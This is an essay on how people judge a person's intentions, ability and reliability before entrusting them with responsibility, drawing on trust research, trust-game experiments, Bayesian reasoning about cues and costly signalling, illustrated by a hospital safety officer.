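# Judging intentions and reliability before entrusting responsibility to people and AI systems

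## What it means to entrust someone with a responsibility

Entrusting someone with a responsibility means giving them discretion over something one cares about, such as a child for an evening or a company's accounts. Before doing so, people judge, carefully or carelessly, whether the other person means well, can do the job and will still do it when it becomes unpleasant. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this judgment for decades, mostly under the name of trust. Some AI systems now act with discretion on people's behalf, which raises the question of whether it makes sense to judge them in the same way.

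Suppose a hospital is choosing a night safety officer. Most of the job is routine. She goes through a list of checks with the operating team before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. But she also has the unusual power to stop an operation if the mark on the patient's skin does not match the consent form. She may have to do so over the objection of a senior surgeon who is tired, sure of himself, and able to make her work difficult long afterwards.

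The case is invented, but the role is close to a real one. In the manual for its surgical safety checklist, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2009) tells hospitals to make one person, often a nurse, responsible for running the checks. This coordinator "can and should" keep the team from continuing until each step is in order. WHO admits that this may "alienate or irritate" colleagues, and concludes that hospitals must choose the coordinator carefully.

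A hospital choosing someone to run safety checks before surgery wants to know whether the candidate can do the job, which means knowing the checks and being able to tell a missing signature from a real danger. It also wants to know whether she means well or would use the post to settle scores with surgeons she dislikes, and whether she will act when doing so could get her into trouble. A candidate can have one of these qualities without the others. A nurse with twenty years in operating theatres may see at once that the team has prepared the wrong leg, and may care a great deal about the patient, but still say nothing, or speak up once, quietly, and stop when the surgeon snaps at her.

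### Trust, reliance and entrusting

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a standard source in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The hospital is vulnerable in this sense because a wrong operation can harm a patient and end in court, and no manager will be in the theatre at three in the morning to monitor the officer.

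A hospital can watch an officer only up to a point while still trusting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the general view that, past some threshold, the more a truster monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a person who trusts another to drive the car straight home, and then secretly follows the whole way, seems no longer to trust the driver. A parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car is preparing for an accident, and still trusts the teenager as much as before. By the same reasoning, the hospital can keep a log and carry insurance without trusting the officer less. If it posts a second officer to check everything she does, it is supervising her, and it also has to find that second officer.

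Trust is narrower than reliance. On the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, to rely on something is to plan on its happening, whatever makes it happen and even if one isn't certain that it will. The hospital relies on its backup generator in this sense. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits, and if he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier's explanation was that when we trust someone we depend on their good will towards us, whereas we can rely on a person's habits or fear. Shoppers who have stopped trusting one another after a poisoning scare may still rely on everyone's fear of the new security guards. Similarly, if the night officer runs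 her checks only because a camera records her, the hospital is relying on the camera rather than on her good will.

Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguish trust from predictability. If a boss always "shoots the messenger," his staff can predict his reaction, so they will not risk bringing him bad news. Philosophers dispute which motive, if any, trust requires. Baier said goodwill, others say self-interest or moral integrity, and Katherine Hawley holds that trust depends on the trustee's commitment, whatever the motive.

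Entrusting is an act, whereas trust is an attitude. Baier modeled trust in general on entrusting, in which one person gives another some of the care of a valued thing and some discretion over how to care for it. Even trivial errands involve discretion. When a reader of her paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has none, Baier replied that the authorities in Washington had sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A child who finds the mailbox sealed has to decide what to do. Discretion also has limits, which a competent trustee can work out without a written list. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind her intentions, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted her with redecorating. Similarly, a hospital safety officer uses her discretion when she halts an operation over a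 mismatched consent form, but she exceeds it if she halts the operation because she prefers another surgical technique.

Asking whether you trust someone is seldom useful unless you also ask, as Mayer and colleagues insist, "trust them to do what?" Most philosophers likewise treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X, or trusts B with some valued thing. Among those who disagree is Paul Faulkner. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind, and concludes that the two-place relation, in which A simply trusts B, is more basic. He may be right about infants, but an appointments committee needs to know what it is trusting the candidate to do, since a colleague it would happily ask to break bad news to a family may be hopeless at contradicting a surgeon.

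People can entrust a responsibility to someone without fully trusting them. A hospital with only one applicant for a vacancy may entrust the night shift to someone it does not much trust. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house while half expecting trouble, in the hope that the responsibility will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It is reasonable when raising children, but less so when staffing an operating theatre.

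Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual disposition to do what the truster counts on her to do, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Levine, Bitterly and colleagues define it in nearly these terms in *Who Is Trustworthy?* (2018), and they complain that researchers have mostly studied how trustworthy people seem and have said little about who then honours the trust. Appearances can mislead the hospital in either direction. If it appoints a plausible candidate who gives way under pressure, a patient may be harmed. If it turns away an abrupt one who would have held firm, it loses a good officer without ever finding out.

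Levine and colleagues note that their definition has an awkward consequence. A person can be trustworthy by meeting bad expectations. A boss may trust an employee to keep quiet about misconduct that endangers the whole organisation, and an employee who does so has been trustworthy towards the boss. A surgeon might likewise count on the night officer to keep quiet about misconduct, but she has to meet the hospital's expectations, which include speaking up.

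### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues also describe how people go from forming an impression of someone to entrusting them with something. Their account, which Levine and colleagues call the dominant paradigm for understanding perceptions of trustworthiness, starts from three qualities that the truster perceives, rightly or wrongly, in the trustee.

Ability is the set of skills and characteristics that give a person influence within a particular domain. The definition is limited to a domain because a manager may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but not with a phone call to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. Integrity is the truster's perception that the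 trustee keeps to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because someone devoted to profit at any cost is also keeping to a principle. People judge integrity from the consistency of past conduct, reports from others, signs of a sense of justice, and whether words and deeds match. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives much the same three grounds for believing a speaker, namely intelligence, character and goodwill.

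Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A mentor with superb abilities and a spotless reputation may not be especially attached to his protégé. If she confides a mistake to him, he may use the information to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the organisation may do worse by telling the wrong people. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most at the start, when the truster can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two deal with each other directly.

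These perceptions, together with the truster's general readiness to trust people, produce trust, which is the willingness to be vulnerable. The truster takes no risk until she acts on that willingness. She first compares her trust with the risk she sees in the situation, which she judges separately from her view of the trustee. If her trust is greater, she takes the risk, as when a manager gives an employee an important account or the night shift. Mayer and colleagues call this "risk taking in relationship" to distinguish it from risks that involve no other party, such as planting a crop that depends on rain. If the employee handles the account well, the manager thinks better of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on what seems to explain the success, and that revised view informs the next decision.

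This scheme works well enough for the hospital. It separates what the candidate is like from how dangerous the night shift is, and it gives the committee headings for its notes. But it doesn't cover the hardest part of the night officer's job.

Courage here means only that a person does what the responsibility requires when threats, authority, temptation or the risk of social disapproval push them to do otherwise. It is not one of the three qualities, and it does not appear in any of the 23 earlier accounts of what produces trust that Mayer and colleagues tabulate.

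Integrity is part of what a hospital needs to judge before it gives an officer the responsibility of stopping surgeons. If she says she would stop any surgeon in the building and then doesn't, colleagues who saw it will think less of her integrity, but the hospital has to choose her before that happens. At the interview she may say sincerely that the patient comes first, and her record may be consistent, perhaps because nobody has ever pushed her hard. The committee can read her principles correctly, rate her integrity high, and still appoint someone who gives way when a surgeon raises his voice.

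In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a middle manager makes a decision that seems inconsistent with his earlier ones, and his employees begin to doubt his integrity. When they learn that he was acting on orders from above, they stop blaming him and their doubts go away. This is a plausible description of how people judge one another, and in most offices the judgement is probably fair. But it is the wrong standard for the safety officer, whose post exists for the occasions when someone senior is mistaken. If she gave way to somebody senior, her colleagues would understand, but the patient would have had the wrong leg operated on, which is the failure the hospital fears.

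Ability and benevolence do not fill the gap either. The hospital needs to distinguish an officer who fails to notice the wrong leg from one who notices and keeps quiet, because training in the checks may fix the first problem but will do little for the second. Counting the courage to confront a surgeon as an ability would blur that difference, though Mayer and colleagues' definition might allow it, since it includes "characteristics" as well as skills. Benevolence can even discourage speaking up, because an officer who is fond of her colleagues has one more reason not to humiliate one of them in front of his team.

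### The trust game

Mayer and colleagues also name no common scale for comparing trust with perceived risk, though they say the truster acts when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. Economists use money as the scale in an experiment called the trust game. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe a simple version in *Trust versus Rationality*. A player receives US$5, which she can either keep, ending the game, or pass to a partner. If she passes it, the experimenter raises it to US$20, and the partner either gives US$10 back to her or keeps all of it. In the basic form, the two are strangers who play once and never meet.

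The game contains all the elements of entrusting in a simple form. The first player makes herself vulnerable to a partner who has discretion, and she cannot monitor or punish him. Passing the money on is worth considering only because she can end up better off than she started.

When should she do it? Let *p* be the probability that the partner returns the money. Keeping it is worth US$5 for certain. Passing it on brings her US$10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so that on average it is worth *p* × US$10. The two options are equal when

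*p* × 10 = 5, that is, when *p* = 0.5.

A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average payoff, should therefore trust if she thinks the chance of return is above 50%, and is indifferent at exactly 50%. If she thinks the chance is 40%, passing the money on is worth US$4 to her, so she should keep her US$5. At 80%, passing it on is worth US$8. A player who dislikes risk will want better than even odds before she gives up a certain US$5.

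In general, the break-even probability is the amount she could have kept divided by the amount she would get back. If the partner's only honest option had been to return US$6, she would have needed to be about 83% sure of him. The US$20 is not part of this calculation, but it should influence her estimate of *p* because it determines what he gains by cheating her, which is US$10. Dunning and colleagues describe what follows if everyone is purely self-interested. The partner will never see her again and loses nothing by keeping the money, so he keeps it. She can predict this, so her *p* is zero and she never trusts anybody.

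The game is good for studying only one part of the hospital's problem. Returning US$10 takes no skill, so a player who hesitates doubts her partner's honesty, not his competence. The University of Cologne describes a companion experiment, the Competence Game, in which people bet money on whether a partner can pass a certain test, such as an intelligence test. When they thought success equally likely in both games, people were markedly more willing to trust a partner's morality than his competence, so the two kinds of trust follow different rules.

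The trust game also puts little pressure on the partner. He is tempted by US$10, usually in private. No superior orders him to keep the money, and he loses no friends by returning it.

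## How people infer what another person intends

People cannot observe another person's intentions, so they infer them from the person's face and manner, and sometimes from what the person chose to do in the past and how that choice was made. The first player in a trust game does this to estimate how likely her partner is to return the money, and a hospital does it to guess how a candidate will behave at three in the morning. People usually form an impression within moments, refine it by asking why the person acted that way, and then revise it, with varying success, as they see more of the person's conduct.

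### The weight of moral character

Psychologists long held that impressions of other people rest on two dimensions, warmth and competence. In 1946 Solomon Asch found that changing "cold" to "warm" in a description of a person led people to judge that person wiser, more altruistic and even better looking. In much of the later research, however, "warmth" covered both friendliness and honesty, although a person can easily have one without the other, as a friendly swindler does.

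In *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation* (2014), Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin tested moral traits and warm traits separately. They asked people how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging someone's morality, warmth or abilities. Participants treated honesty, fairness, courage and loyalty as mainly moral traits, sociability and playfulness as mainly warm ones, and kindness as both. Other participants then rated people they knew. The purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variance in overall impressions as the purely warm traits did.

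Ratings of acquaintances can't show what causes what, since people may think a colleague is honest because they like him. Goodwin and colleagues also varied the traits of imaginary people in twelve roles, from surgeon to shop cashier. Moral traits had more influence than warm ones in three quarters of the roles and about as much in the rest, and the difference was larger for more important roles. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter on this research, describes experiments from 1998 in which moral traits also had more than twice the effect of competence on overall impressions.

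One explanation is that we use a person's morality to judge what he is likely to do to us, and his competence and sociability to judge how effectively he will do it. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin tested this in 2016 and found that participants wanted a moral person to be capable and sociable too, but wanted an immoral person to be incompetent and unsociable. For example, a hospital safety officer who wants revenge on surgeons can do more harm if she is clever and well liked.

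Melnikoff and Bailey objected in 2018 that people value morality only when it suits their goals. Participants playing a prosecutor preferred a merciless juror to a merciful one, and participants choosing a spy for their own side preferred a dishonest spy. Yet the same participants said they would rather have the merciful juror and the honest spy as friends. *Moral Character* concludes that morality dominates overall impressions, though not every choice of a person for a purpose. That is a fair reading, but it limits what an appointments committee can learn from the research, since the committee is choosing a person for a purpose. *Multiple Reputations*, a review of work on how people choose partners, likewise notes that some tasks call for a competent partner more than a warm one.

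People may also dislike moral conduct when it reflects badly on them. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) gave White participants a task that steered them into picking a Black man as the culprit in a robbery. Participants who did the task thought poorly of someone who had refused to do it because he thought it was racist, while observers who had not done the task mostly liked him. The experiment suggests that surgeons who have ignored a checklist are poor judges of a nurse who insists on it. It does not show that people dislike morality as such, because the participants may have thought the man who refused was self-righteous rather than moral.

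Judgments of a person's morality also affect judgments of their skill. In six studies with 1,567 participants, *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) found that people considered someone less competent after learning that he had cheated or acted selfishly, even though people generally believe that morality and competence are independent. A committee that hears about a candidate's false expense claims may, without noticing, also rate her knowledge of surgical procedure lower.

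### Faces and first impressions

People begin judging someone's trustworthiness before they know anything about how that person behaves. *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?* (Qi, Li and Du, 2018) cites earlier evidence that people can form a view after seeing a stranger's face for about 33 milliseconds.

In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) tested whether a person's facial appearance affects how much money others entrust to them. They made two versions of each of 20 computer-generated faces, one altered to look more trustworthy and the other less. All the faces were hairless and had neutral expressions. In each of 40 rounds of a trust game, participants decided how much of 100 virtual pounds to send to the person they believed was behind the face. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could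 supposedly return some of it. Participants sent 42% more to the trustworthy-looking versions, an average of 61.91 pounds compared with 43.69 for the others.

Only 15 people took part in that experiment, but the result has held up. When Rezlescu and colleagues raised the stakes to £5 a round and paid out one round drawn at random, trustworthy-looking faces attracted 40% more money. Qi and colleagues used photographs of real people. Their 32 students gave an average of 5.64 yuan out of 10 to faces that others had rated trustworthy, and 4.14 to faces with low ratings.

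People rely much less on first impressions when they can see a record of past behavior. In another experiment, Rezlescu and colleagues showed participants how each partner had behaved in earlier games. Partners with a good history received 67.39 pounds on average, and those with a bad one received 20.65. Partners with trustworthy-looking faces still received 6% more than those with untrustworthy-looking faces, whether their history was good or bad. The record was unusually informative because it showed how often the partner had returned money in the same game. Faces may matter more when the record is vaguer, as with a job reference.

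Other irrelevant or nearly irrelevant facts have a similar effect. In a second experiment by Qi and colleagues, students gave 5.19 yuan to partners with a high stated income and 4.89 yuan to partners with a low one. People may treat a trustworthy-looking face as evidence of a trustworthy person whether or not it is, and Rezlescu and colleagues do not claim that it is.

### Reading a motive from a choice

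People's actions are better evidence of their intentions than their faces, but a good deed can have a bad motive or hardly any motive. Dishonest people, for example, return lost wallets when someone is watching. In one experiment, a child mowed a neighbour's lawn after his mother suggested it, and people praised him less if he did it grudgingly, presumably because they credited his mother with the good deed. Observers therefore consider how someone makes a choice as well as what he chooses.

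People notice how quickly someone makes a decision. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate deliberated for a long time before deciding. In one version both men handed the wallet in, and in the other both kept the money. Readers thought better of Justin than of Nate when both were honest, and worse of him when both stole. They also rated Justin as much more certain of his decision (6.17 out of 7, against 2.33 for Nate), and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in their moral judgments.

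Critcher and colleagues compare the decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives. The contest ends quickly if one side is much stronger, so a long contest suggests that the sides are nearly equal. A man who takes an hour to decide against stealing must therefore have been seriously tempted.

Their second experiment tested this explanation with 553 students, each of whom read one version of a story. Pamela, a poor mother, has a rich employer who offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She decides in either three seconds or three days. When she accepted, students condemned her more if she had decided quickly, and they inferred that money had influenced her more. When she refused, students thought only slightly better of her for deciding quickly, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.09). The evidence that speed affects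 moral judgments is therefore stronger for bad decisions than for good ones.

A quick decision can also mean that someone lost their temper, which people judge differently. Critcher and Inbar (2013) explain in *When Does a Defendant's Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?* that emotional impulsiveness can reduce blame, whereas a rash decision made calmly increases it. Speed is also hard to interpret in responsible work, because a quick decision can be well-intentioned but careless. A safety officer who halts an operation within three seconds probably did not weigh her career against the risk to the patient's leg, but she may not have read the consent form properly.

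Another sign is whether a person helps without first working out what he stands to lose. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with games played for money. In the first, players could check how much helping would cost before they decided. In the second, the researchers measured how long players spent considering the cost. In both, players who helped without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated and then helped, and they were in fact more trustworthy. Critcher and colleagues based their finding about speed on stories, and these experiments support it with real money at stake.

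It may seem odd to prefer a helper who has not thought about the cost, since the help is the same. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate Without Looking*, explain the preference with a model in which one player may look at the cost of cooperating and the other decides whether to go on dealing with him. Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose that helping a friend usually costs a man US$1, but one time in twenty it costs him US$50, and that keeping the friendship is worth US$10 to him. If he looks at the cost each time, he will help when it is US$1 and back out when it is US$50. His friend gains US$5 whenever he helps but loses US$200 when he lets her down. On average she therefore loses US$5.25 each time she depends on a man who looks:

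0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 200 = −5.25

She is better off ending the friendship. If she can see whether he looks, and stays only if he doesn't, he pays an average of US$3.45 for each favour (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50). That is less than the friendship is worth to him, so he is better off not looking. She cares whether he calculates because a man who does is likely to fail her on the rare occasion when she needs him most.

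The same worry may explain why people trust those who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. In 2016, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett reported that people preferred partners who refused to push, and trusted them with more money in economic games. Someone willing to sacrifice a stranger to save more people might one day sacrifice you for the same reason, so you have reason to be wary of him as a friend even if he is right about the trolley.

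*The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* describes an experiment in which people rated someone who tended to stick to moral rules slightly higher on warmth and competence combined than someone who tended to judge by consequences (4.44 against 4.26). Participants rated the person who judged by consequences 4.65 for competence but only 3.79 for warmth, so they apparently thought him capable but rather cold. A hospital that needed someone to ration intensive-care beds in an emergency might well want such a person.

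Trusters also need to ask whom a choice shows goodwill towards. In research by Hughes (2017), people judged someone who put those close to him ahead of the greater good to be more moral than someone who was impartial. That kind of loyalty is welcome in a friend, but a safety officer who shows it to a surgeon friend could put a patient at risk of losing a leg.

### Diagnostic situations

How quickly a person decides and how much he calculates are clues to how he weighed his motives. Situations in which his motives conflict give more direct evidence. Researchers who study close relationships call these diagnostic situations. One partner depends on the other, but their interests conflict, so a partner who cares about her would act differently from one who does not.

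Helping reveals the most about people's motives when they give something up to do it and are free not to help. Suppose a woman falls ill during the week her husband has planned to spend climbing with friends. If he gives up the trip, she learns something about how much he cares for her. If he had no plans, his staying at home would tell her little, because a selfish husband might have stayed too. She also learns less if her mother threatened never to speak to him again unless he stayed, since he might then be acting out of fear.

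People infer a helper's intentions from how much he gives up, which need not match how much the recipient benefits. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which people decide whether to contribute to a common project and observers then decide whom to trust. In the model, a contribution earns trust because it shows that the person is willing to bear a cost, as he will have to do to repay that trust. Observers should therefore be as impressed by a costly contribution that achieves nothing as by an equally costly one that achieves a great deal.

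People may work pleasantly with a colleague for years and still have little idea of what that colleague is like. If a nurse and a surgeon want the same thing every night, they will get on well whether or not either would put the patient ahead of the other's approval. The hospital would learn more about them from a single night when the surgeon wanted to begin before the nurse had finished the checks.

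### How much a cue should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says how much any of these cues is worth. Let *g* be the truster's estimate, before seeing the cue, that the other person means well. Let *a* be the share of well-meaning people who show the cue, and *b* the share of ill-meaning people who show it. After seeing the cue, her estimate should be

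*g* × *a* / (*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*).

Suppose a committee is interviewing an applicant and thinks that 60% of similar applicants mean well. She is friendly at the interview, as are 80% of well-meaning applicants and 60% of ill-meaning ones. Out of 100 such applicants, 48 of the 60 who mean well would be friendly, and so would 24 of the 40 who mean ill. Since 48 of the 72 friendly applicants mean well, the committee should raise its estimate of the chance that she means well from 60% to about 67%.

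Suppose instead it learns that she once reported a mistake of her own that nobody else would have discovered. Suppose also that 50% of well-meaning applicants have done something similar, but only 5% of ill-meaning ones have. Of the 100 applicants, that makes 30 well-meaning ones and 2 ill-meaning ones, so the estimate rises to 30 out of 32, or about 94%.

Reporting the mistake is a much stronger cue than friendliness, although fewer well-meaning people show it. A cue's strength depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 10 for reporting the mistake and only about 1.3 for friendliness. In a diagnostic situation the ratio is large because people who mean ill have a reason to act differently.

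A missing cue is also evidence, though people may misjudge how strong it is. The estimate falls to about 44% if the applicant has never reported a mistake of her own, and to about 43% if she is unfriendly. The committee has no more reason to count the missing report against her than the unfriendliness, because half of all well-meaning applicants have never reported such a mistake either, and some of them may never have had one to report.

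### Why cheap cues lose their value

These ratios can change once people know what the committee is looking for. Suppose a book of interview advice tells applicants to describe a mistake they owned up to, and the committee can't check the story. If 25% of ill-meaning applicants now tell one, and 50% of well-meaning applicants still do, the story raises the estimate from 60% to only 75%. If half of the ill-meaning applicants tell one, the estimate stays at 60%.

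Rezlescu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to appearance. Anyone can change their hairstyle or clothes to look honest, so these should reveal little about honesty. A cue that is hard to imitate could stay informative, but not every such cue is. The shape of a face, for example, may be hard to change and still be useless as evidence. Some theorists have proposed that sincere emotion is a signal of cooperative intent that is difficult to fake. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* raises a problem for this idea. If a signal is difficult but not impossible for cheats to produce, those who manage it will prosper and should eventually become more common.

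A signal stays honest if it is worth sending for those who mean well but not for those who don't. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that this can happen because honest signallers lose less by sending the signal or gain more from it. A chick's begging is an honest sign of hunger if food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one. Helping can show that someone intends to keep a promise if helping is worthwhile only for those who mean to keep it.

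A costly signal is weakest where a dishonest person has the most to gain from being trusted. Suppose a firm makes new agents pay for their own training before it gives them any clients. An agent who plans to stay expects to gain US$30,000 from the job, and one who plans to leave with the client list expects US$5,000. If the training costs US$1,000, both will pay, and the firm learns nothing about their intentions. If it costs US$10,000, only the agent who plans to stay will pay. But if a rival would pay US$100,000 for the client list, the dishonest agent would pay more for the training than the honest one, and raising the price would drive the honest agents away first.

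People seem to understand costly signals without any instruction. Ohtsubo's *Costly reputation maintenance behavior is a building block of human cooperation* describes an experiment in which participants could refuse to give a resource to a partner who had earlier been uncooperative. Such a refusal is justified, but it can look like greed to others. Participants could also throw away the resource they had kept, though they weren't told why they might want to. They did so more often after a justified refusal than after an unjustified one, and other participants tended to give to those who had thrown the resource away and not to those who had kept it. Throwing it away made it harder to believe that they had refused out of greed.

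People sometimes help without calculating just for show. Jordan and colleagues found that participants were more likely to do this when others could see how they decided. Even so, those who did it were more trustworthy than those who calculated. A likely reason is that the display is risky, since someone who really doesn't check how much he will have to give up will sometimes have to give up a lot. If he can check in secret, he avoids that risk, and the display should lose its value as a sign of trustworthiness.

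Signals that anyone can easily send can still be informative. *Predictable and predictive emotions* points to many experiments in which strangers who meet only once build trust, especially if they can talk or show emotion. Under Bayes' rule, an easily made promise is still evidence of good intentions as long as ill-meaning people make it less often than well-meaning ones, perhaps because some ill-meaning people dislike lying or suspect that they will meet the other person again.

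### Revising the estimate

Bayes' rule also applies when evidence accumulates, so weak evidence in the applicant's favour should help her a little. If the committee already knows that she reported her own mistake, learning that she is also friendly should raise its estimate from 94% to about 95%, provided the two cues are independent among well-meaning people and among ill-meaning people.

In research with 720 participants, *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* (2024) found that people appeared to take a simple average of everything relevant they had learned about a person. Mildly favorable information can therefore lower their overall judgment. If the applicant earns nine points out of ten for reporting the mistake and six for friendliness, a committee that averages will give her seven and a half, when it would have given her nine had it known only that she reported the mistake.

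Immoral acts usually change an impression more than moral acts do, and here people's judgments are closer to Bayes' rule. Most people behave decently most of the time, so another decent act is weak evidence of good intentions, but a theft is stronger evidence of bad ones because honest people rarely steal. Suppose that 1% of well-meaning applicants and 20% of ill-meaning ones have stolen from an employer. Learning of one theft should then lower a 94% estimate that an applicant is well-meaning to about 43%. For ability, *Moral Character* notes, good performances count for more than bad ones. An excellent nurse may perform badly one night, but someone who doesn't know the checks is unlikely to carry them out perfectly.

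Bad impressions may be easier to repair than the older research suggested. Siegel and colleagues (2018) had people watch others decide whether to give someone mild electric shocks in return for money. The observers were less certain of their impressions of people who behaved badly than of people who behaved well, and changed those impressions more readily. The results may differ because the older studies mostly described extreme and rare acts. For example, people might revise their poor opinion of a new colleague who was selfish in the first week, but never of one who stole.

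Revising a judgement of someone also depends on remembering what they did. People remember cheating particularly well when the cheat looked trustworthy, because it surprised them. In *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, Mieth, Schaper and colleagues (2020) asked participants in a game played for money to predict how well they would remember each partner's behaviour. On average, participants expected to remember it better when it fitted the partner's face, whereas earlier experiments had found the reverse for actual memory. Mieth and colleagues point out that someone who expects to remember a cheat may make little effort to do so. A manager who catches a shifty-looking employee in a lie may therefore see no need to write it down, although he is more likely to forget it than a lie told by an employee who looks honest.

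## How often judgements of trustworthiness are right

A committee choosing among applicants can go wrong in two ways. It may misjudge what share of applicants mean well, for example by assuming 60% when the true figure is 80%. It may also be unable to tell which applicants mean well. In Bayes' rule, the first error is a wrong starting estimate, *g*, and the second comes from relying on cues that well-meaning and ill-meaning people show about equally often. The two errors need different remedies, and researchers have measured them in different experiments.

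### What people expect of strangers

In 2009 Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning asked players in a trust game how likely their partner was to return the money. Dunning and colleagues report that the average answer was 45% in one study and 59% in another. In fact, 79% of partners returned the money in the first study and 90% did in the second.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning also asked the players what chance of winning they would require before betting US$5 on a lottery that paid US$10. The average was 62% in the first study and 75% in the second, well above the break-even point of 50%, so the players disliked risk. Only 30% of them thought the chance that their partner would pay was at least as high as the chance they required for the lottery. Yet 64% passed the money on in the first study and 56% in the second. Dunning and colleagues argue that they did so largely because they felt they ought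 to.

Most of these players would have done well to trust, by their own standards. In both studies, money was returned more often than the average player required a lottery to pay out before betting on it. In the first study, handing over the US$5 brought back an average of US$7.90, so a player who kept it gave up an average of US$2.90.

People do not always underestimate strangers. In three of the games that Levine and colleagues ran, only 42% to 51% of trustees returned half of the money or lottery tickets they had received, so someone who expected 45% or 59% to do so would have been roughly right. There is also some evidence that people overestimate strangers. It comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In *The role of facial cues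 in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024), 300 people played the game once with an anonymous partner. Of these, 66% believed that their partner had cooperated, but only 56% cooperated.

Strangers' conduct therefore varies a great deal with the game, and people may not adjust their expectations enough. Dunning and colleagues also report that partners return money less often when the first player's decision is completely private. A hospital can't apply a laboratory figure of 79% or 90% to applicants for a night shift.

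People can lose money by trusting too much or too little. *The Right Amount of Trust* compares people's incomes with how far they trust others, and finds that income is highest among those who trust moderately. Very trusting people seem to be cheated more often, while very distrustful people miss profitable opportunities. The estimated cost of trusting far too much or far too little is similar to the income a person loses by not going to college. The comparison doesn't prove that distrust makes people poor, since poverty may also make people distrustful.

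### Why pessimism lasts

If people are too pessimistic about others, asymmetric feedback may explain why they don't learn better. People who trust a cheat find out, usually painfully, but those who refuse to trust someone honest never discover their mistake, because that person has no chance to prove them wrong.

Suppose that 80% of employees are reliable, and that a new manager will stop delegating if the first two employees she tries both let her down. This will happen to one manager in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). She will conclude that employees are unreliable, and because she no longer delegates, she won't see evidence to the contrary. A manager whose first two employees both do well may think too highly of employees, but she will keep delegating and soon meet one who lets her down. So after some years the average manager will be too pessimistic, even if managers as a group started with the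 right estimate.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this explanation in 2010, in *Why So Cynical?*. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game. Some participants learned the other person's decision only if they had trusted that person, some always learned it, and some never did. The psychologist Jeremy Dean gives the figures in *The Trust Gap*. The 120 participants saw 56 videos, and each time they could keep €7.50 or hand it over in the hope of receiving half of €30. They expected 52% of the people in the videos to share the money, but 80% did. Participants who always learned the outcome raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time.

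Participants who received full feedback became less cynical than both other groups. Offering money for accurate estimates did not eliminate the pessimism, so people weren't merely being careless or trying to seem worldly. The experiment is good evidence that complete information can correct low expectations, but weaker evidence that incomplete information caused them, since the participants were already pessimistic when they arrived.

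The results for participants who learned only about the people they trusted are puzzling. Someone who trusted 20 of the 56 would have seen about 16 of them share the money, which ought to have taught her that most people do. She may have credited her own judgement in choosing those 20 and gone on thinking badly of the other 36. An appointments committee could easily make the same mistake. If most of its appointees do well, it may conclude that it kept out the bad applicants, although it doesn't know how the people it rejected would have behaved. It could find out a little by occasionally giving a doubtful candidate a job in which failure would do little harm.

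Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote, in a summary in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* (Psychologie Aktuell), that the pessimism "vanishes" with full feedback. But in Dean's figures it shrank from 28 percentage points to nine, and something else may explain the remaining nine.

The same summary mentions the possibility that people underestimate others as a precaution. This makes sense where a cheat can do more harm than an honest partner can do good. In the game with the videos, however, trusting a cheat and refusing an honest person each cost €7.50, so there was no advantage in being pessimistic. Caution also doesn't require a false belief, because a cautious person can estimate the odds correctly and require better odds before trusting someone.

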